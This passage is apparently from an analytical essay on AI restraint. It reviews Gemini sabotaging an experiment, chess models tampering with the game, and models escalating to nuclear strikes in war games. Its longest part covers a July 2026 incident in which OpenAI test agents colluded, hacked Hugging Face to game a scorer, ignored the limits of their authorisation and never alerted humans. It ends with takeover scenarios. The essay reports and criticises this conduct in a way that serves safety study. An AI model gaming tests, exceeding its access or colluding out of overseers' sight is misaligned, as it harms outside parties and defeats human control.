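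Suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour either. In 12 of its 20 runs of the AI company scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. There were too few runs to tell whether it misbehaved more when it was suspicious, perhaps because it thought nothing was at stake, or whether the suspicion made no difference. Poor behaviour by a suspicious model is therefore also hard to interpret, since the model might have been more careful if it had thought that real people would suffer.

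### Chess players that stopped playing chess

No one's safety was at stake in Palisade Research's 2025 experiment, but it is closer to the original argument about closed domains. Palisade, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had language models play chess against a much stronger program. Some interfered with the game instead of trying to win by playing. *Good Models, Bad Choices* gives the rates as 88 percent for OpenAI's o3, 36 percent for o1-preview and 13.6 percent for DeepSeek-R1. All three are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), the older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to interfere only after a hint that normal play wouldn't succeed.

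Chess was supposed to be the clearest example of a closed domain, and a program that can only choose moves is confined to it. But a language model with access to a computer can also use what it learned about computers in training to affect the software that runs the game. So a closed task doesn't confine a system with wider knowledge and access. Omohundro had predicted that a chess machine would consider actions outside the game, and Müller and Cannon had thought that doing so required a kind of intelligence that would also let a machine question its goals. The models in Palisade's experiment considered actions outside the game and kept trying to win.

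Interfering with a game is far less serious than seizing power. A model may also have interpreted the task as allowing anything, as a person might when given an impossible puzzle, in which case it misunderstood the task rather than defying anybody. But the behavior is still a problem for people who hope to keep a powerful system safe by giving it a narrow job, because they, like the coffee robot's designers, would have to rule out every trick in advance.

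*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models from all the frontier AI companies still cheat in similar ways on a range of tasks. Cheating isn't inevitable, though, since on most of the tasks at least one model rarely did it. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason increased cheating substantially, and so did letting them reason for longer. This gives some support to Byrnes, who expects training on results to wear away the decency that models learn from human text. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived further reinforcement learning, although this mainly rewarded harmless behaviour.

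### Leaders in a nuclear crisis

The last experiment gave models far more destructive options. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced their intended move, and secretly chose their actual move. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

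| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

News reports used the figure of 95 percent for two different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for games in which both sides made nuclear threats, and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses it for games in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. Each happened in 20 of the 21 games.

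No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender, even when it was losing. When one side took nuclear action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time, and only 18 percent of the time if the first side had used tactical nuclear weapons. Models that de-escalated became less aggressive but didn't concede anything.

Models deliberately chose all-out war less often than the table suggests. Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that this rule caused two of the three all-out wars. In both, the rule changed a move by GPT-5.2, which had already gone as far as a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

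The role-play objection is stronger here than in the blackmail study. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini often mentioned this reputation when it explained its moves. Every game also had a winner, so a model playing to win had little reason to concede. Payne had no human players to compare with the models, though he cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that other experts had not yet reviewed his paper.

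In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026), Payne said that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that military planners already use such systems for advice. The most useful result on restraint is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently when a game had a deadline. It was cautious in games without one, where it usually did what it had announced and lost every time to the other models. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 percent of the games. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint, and some predicted more of it on the very turn it attacked.

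An agent that cares about winning could behave this way. Holding back helps it only while it can still recover later, which it can't do on the last turn of a losing game. The games with deadlines also involved different crises, so Payne can't be sure that the deadlines alone caused the change. But someone who had watched GPT-5.2 only in the games without a deadline, where it used nuclear weapons in one game out of six, might have concluded that it was reluctant to use them.

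## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the agents that held back

The blackmail and war-game experiments took place in invented settings, and models often suspect that they are being tested. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of a real company, Hugging Face, which stores AI models and datasets for developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that OpenAI had given them, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face.

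*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents were thinking. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and in less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

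### What the agents were after

Each agent had to extract a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a program by exploiting one specific weakness. For an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs, that weakness didn't lead to the flag, so the task was impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

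The agents soon worked out the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also check how they had found each flag. They looked for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents had found the flags, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

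Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list each agent's reasons. Most agents had several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
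| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, but they roughly match what Omohundro expected of his chess machine. Two thirds of these agents sought generally useful infrastructure or credentials, which the blogger thezvi (2026) describes as instrumental convergence in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

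There is little sign that the agents wanted power for its own sake. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the programs in its test. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seems to have lost interest in the attack, which an agent that valued control over Hugging Face in itself would have had no reason to do. However, its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

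### What they wrote about permission

The agents mostly knew that they were doing something OpenAI hadn't authorised. In a sample of 10 to 30 records, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often described their own or other agents' behaviour as unintended. They found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

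Neither reason is evidence that OpenAI would have approved. An agent that finds its task impossible should report that, and the other agents had no more authority than this one. As in the blackmail experiments, some of the agents recognised that an action was wrong and took it anyway.

This case does not fit the uncertainty claim well. Russell's robot waits because it is unsure whether its owner would object, but these agents had good evidence that people would. A machine that shared people's goals would have stopped without needing to ask.

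OpenAI thinks training may have contributed to the July attack. During one of the training runs behind the research model, complicated cheating became more common, including attempts to find hidden files and to probe the limits of the agents' tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Byrnes expects training on results to have this kind of effect, but with only one run and nothing to compare it to, we can't tell how much of the attack was due to training.

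Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records for agents that tried to alert humans to the hacking or cheating, or considered it. They found none that tried and between three and six that considered it, but none of these looked for a way to reach someone. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another asked itself whether it could notify anyone and answered "No user."

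A clearly marked channel for raising concerns might have helped, as one did in the blackmail scenario. But even without one, agents can stop and write in their final answer that something has gone wrong.

The agents asked one another for permission, and developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to hold off and vetoing a plan. When one of the leaders of the attack asked the group to wait while it prepared to copy some data, others reasoned that they should respect the request. So these systems were able to defer, but they deferred to other agents with the same goal, which gave little protection against a bad plan. One agent announced a risky step, said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, and allowed about 40 seconds for objections.

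OpenAI describes another agent that considered running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and that its instructions covered a test target, not an outside company. It paused, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI uses this case to illustrate how agents could be manipulated if they don't reliably distrust goals from other agents.

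### The agent that refused, and some that hesitated

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. It noticed that another agent probably controlled a Hugging Face account and had used it to upload malicious datasets, perhaps to reach hidden records of earlier tests. It concluded that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away. OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so this account is a paraphrase.

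The agent's reason, at least in the paraphrase, was that the activity was malicious. It didn't mention the risk of getting caught or losing marks. Of all the agents in the incident, it came closest to the kind of hesitation people hope for from an AI. But it was judging another agent's actions, which may be easier than judging its own plan, and the investigators don't report how it would have answered if it had been the one to find the way into Hugging Face.

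The refusal made no difference to Hugging Face because hundreds of other agents carried on, but reporting the attack could have made a large difference. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of refusing, about 693 would still attack. If each instead had an independent 1 percent chance of alerting a person, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9 percent. Agents that run on the same model don't decide independently, so the true chance would be lower, but a developer who wants protection from a large group of agents still gains more from rare whistleblowers than from rare refusers.

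Other agents objected to particular steps but stayed in the attack. One obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete machines Hugging Face was using. It held back because it saw huge ethical risks, and as far as the investigators know, it never restarted or deleted anything. But it kept exploring with credentials it had no right to use.

In a third case, an agent realised that it could send email from the account of a stranger whose system the agents had broken into. It considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but wondered whether this would be appropriate and asked the group to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as unwanted contact and social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent obeyed.

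The agent that vetoed the email was apparently the same one that had found the working Hugging Face credentials and then worked out how to extract files from the company's servers. It objected to deceiving a person even though it had already helped break into a company. The objection is also odd because the email was the only one of these plans in which the agents would have asked a human for permission, albeit from a hijacked account. A rule against manipulating people is worth having, but an agent that follows one can evidently still be willing to steal.

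Several agents hesitated for reasons unrelated to ethics. The group wanted volunteers for experiments that could make the volunteer fail its own task. One agent promised to take down the program it was supposed to break into, so that an easier version could replace it, and then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent told the volunteer that it had nothing to lose, because it had already seen its flag and the scorer would disqualify it anyway, and that the result would save hundreds of others. The volunteer reasoned that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget but that fairness required it to keep its promise, and it appears to have gone ahead. An agent with a very large budget left had similar doubts about an experiment that might reveal how the scorer worked, and others persuaded it too.

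The agent that had first proposed studying the scorer in this way, by contrast, dismantled its own version minutes before handing in its work. It had put the risk to its own task at more than 10 percent and thought the experiment would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases. This is a kind of restraint, but it comes from the same expected-value calculation that keeps the coffee robot from attacking its owner. The agent would presumably have gone ahead if the odds had been better.

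The volunteers also complicate the idea that any goal-directed machine will fight to keep running. Bostrom had allowed for exceptions among software that can copy itself. thezvi thinks the agents cooperated roughly as near-identical decision-makers should if each expects the others to reason as it does. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents on shared tasks, and it believes this habit spread to situations where it didn't want them to cooperate. On either explanation, someone trying to stop the group couldn't have relied on each agent to act out of self-preservation.

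### The 500 that did not join

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, but the other 500 probably didn't all decline to take part. Wijk and colleagues don't count refusals, but they report that of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined. At most about 53 of those stayed out, so around 450 of the 500 must have come from the rest of the board's users.

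Many of those 450 probably never faced the choice. Some agents had small budgets and finished before the attack began on 11 July. Many others stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents that reached the board at the height of the attack joined very quickly. The tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI tested but that never found the board didn't show restraint either, since nobody had invited them to do anything.

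We can't apply the 90 percent figure to AI agents in general. Agents mostly found the board because they had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat, so the group was full of agents willing to break rules. Nearly all of them also ran on one model, so their 700 decisions to join are weaker evidence than 700 decisions by different people would be, and are closer to repeated observations of one disposition. The agent that refused probably ran on that model too. If so, the same model could join or refuse depending on what it had read and done beforehand.

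### How far to trust the findings

OpenAI had weakened the agents' usual restraint before the test. Companies train models to refuse hacking requests, and a model that refused would get no score on a hacking test. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI said the models ran "with reduced cyber refusals". It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity, and Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions.

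Because OpenAI had reduced the agents' refusals, the incident doesn't show how often a model with its ordinary safeguards would join such an attack. It does show that the agents could still tell the attack was out of bounds. Loosemore and others hoped that this much understanding would restrain a machine, but in this incident it rarely did so on its own.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which let them examine events from 26 June to 13 July and answer seven agreed questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that some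 of their judgement calls reflected a worry that a harsh process would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

The investigators couldn't run the research model that had done most of the attacking, and they couldn't read 1,300 records by hand, because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). So they relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. Mother Jones reports that one investigator half-seriously called the project a "slop-vestigation". Greenblatt had no strong reason to think that the model would sabotage the work, but he expects that future investigators will probably have such reasons.

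A sympathetic reader might overstate how serious the agents' ethical doubts were. On the other hand, the investigators ran twelve searches across the full set of records, and none looked for agents that declined. An agent that saw the attack, decided against joining and returned to its own task would have left much less of a trace than one that joined. The one known refusal is therefore a minimum, though there were probably not many more among the agents present at the time, since so few of them stayed out.

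### Was this halfway to a takeover?

Cotra went further in an essay giving her own view. She wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", Mother Jones reports. The earlier incidents mostly involved single agents that edited a test or looked up an answer. This one involved more than a thousand agents working on long projects, and some agents passed their work to successors when their time ran out.

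Cotra worries that after another jump of that size, agents might set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruit newer models to it, and weaken the systems meant to detect them. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more of its work to AI, and governments and armies would come to depend on the results. She thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, which is a much narrower prediction than a takeover in that time.

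A later event makes the first step easier to imagine. Between 13 and 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. Wijk and colleagues could not examine this episode because it fell outside their agreed dates.

Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, is less alarmed. He wrote before the investigators published, so he wasn't answering Cotra, but his argument applies to hers. He counts about 17,600 recovered agent actions and says they "do not make a rogue AI". He separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. OpenAI had lowered the safeguards and set tasks that nobody could solve. One of its teams had also seen agents leaving messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem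 in July didn't know how significant this was. A more careful company using the same models might have prevented the incident.

That is a fair criticism of anyone who explains the attack purely by AI motives. But it is less reassuring about the future, because safety would then depend on every developer avoiding such mistakes while the models get better at exploiting them. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and expects other companies' models, including ones anybody can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

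The agents' goal is a better reason to doubt Cotra's figure. They were trying to pass a test, seldom thought about hiding from people, and aimed most of their deception at an automated scorer. Cotra replies that they could easily have concealed more if they had been trying to fool human investigators. That may be true, but the investigators weren't allowed to test what the agents would have done under other conditions, so there is no direct evidence either way from the investigation.

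What "50%" measures is also unclear. Cotra compares how ambitious, cooperative and deceptive the agents were with how they would have to be for a takeover. On Carlsmith's premises, the incident was much nearer the beginning. It supports his claim that safe systems are hard to build, but it did far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and he thought people would more likely than not keep control even after damage on that scale. In this case, people kept control fairly easily once they noticed what was happening. Hugging Face cut the agents off, and OpenAI shut down the research model, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. However, the agents had made no serious preparations against a human response, so the ease of stopping them is little evidence that a group that had prepared would be easy to stop.
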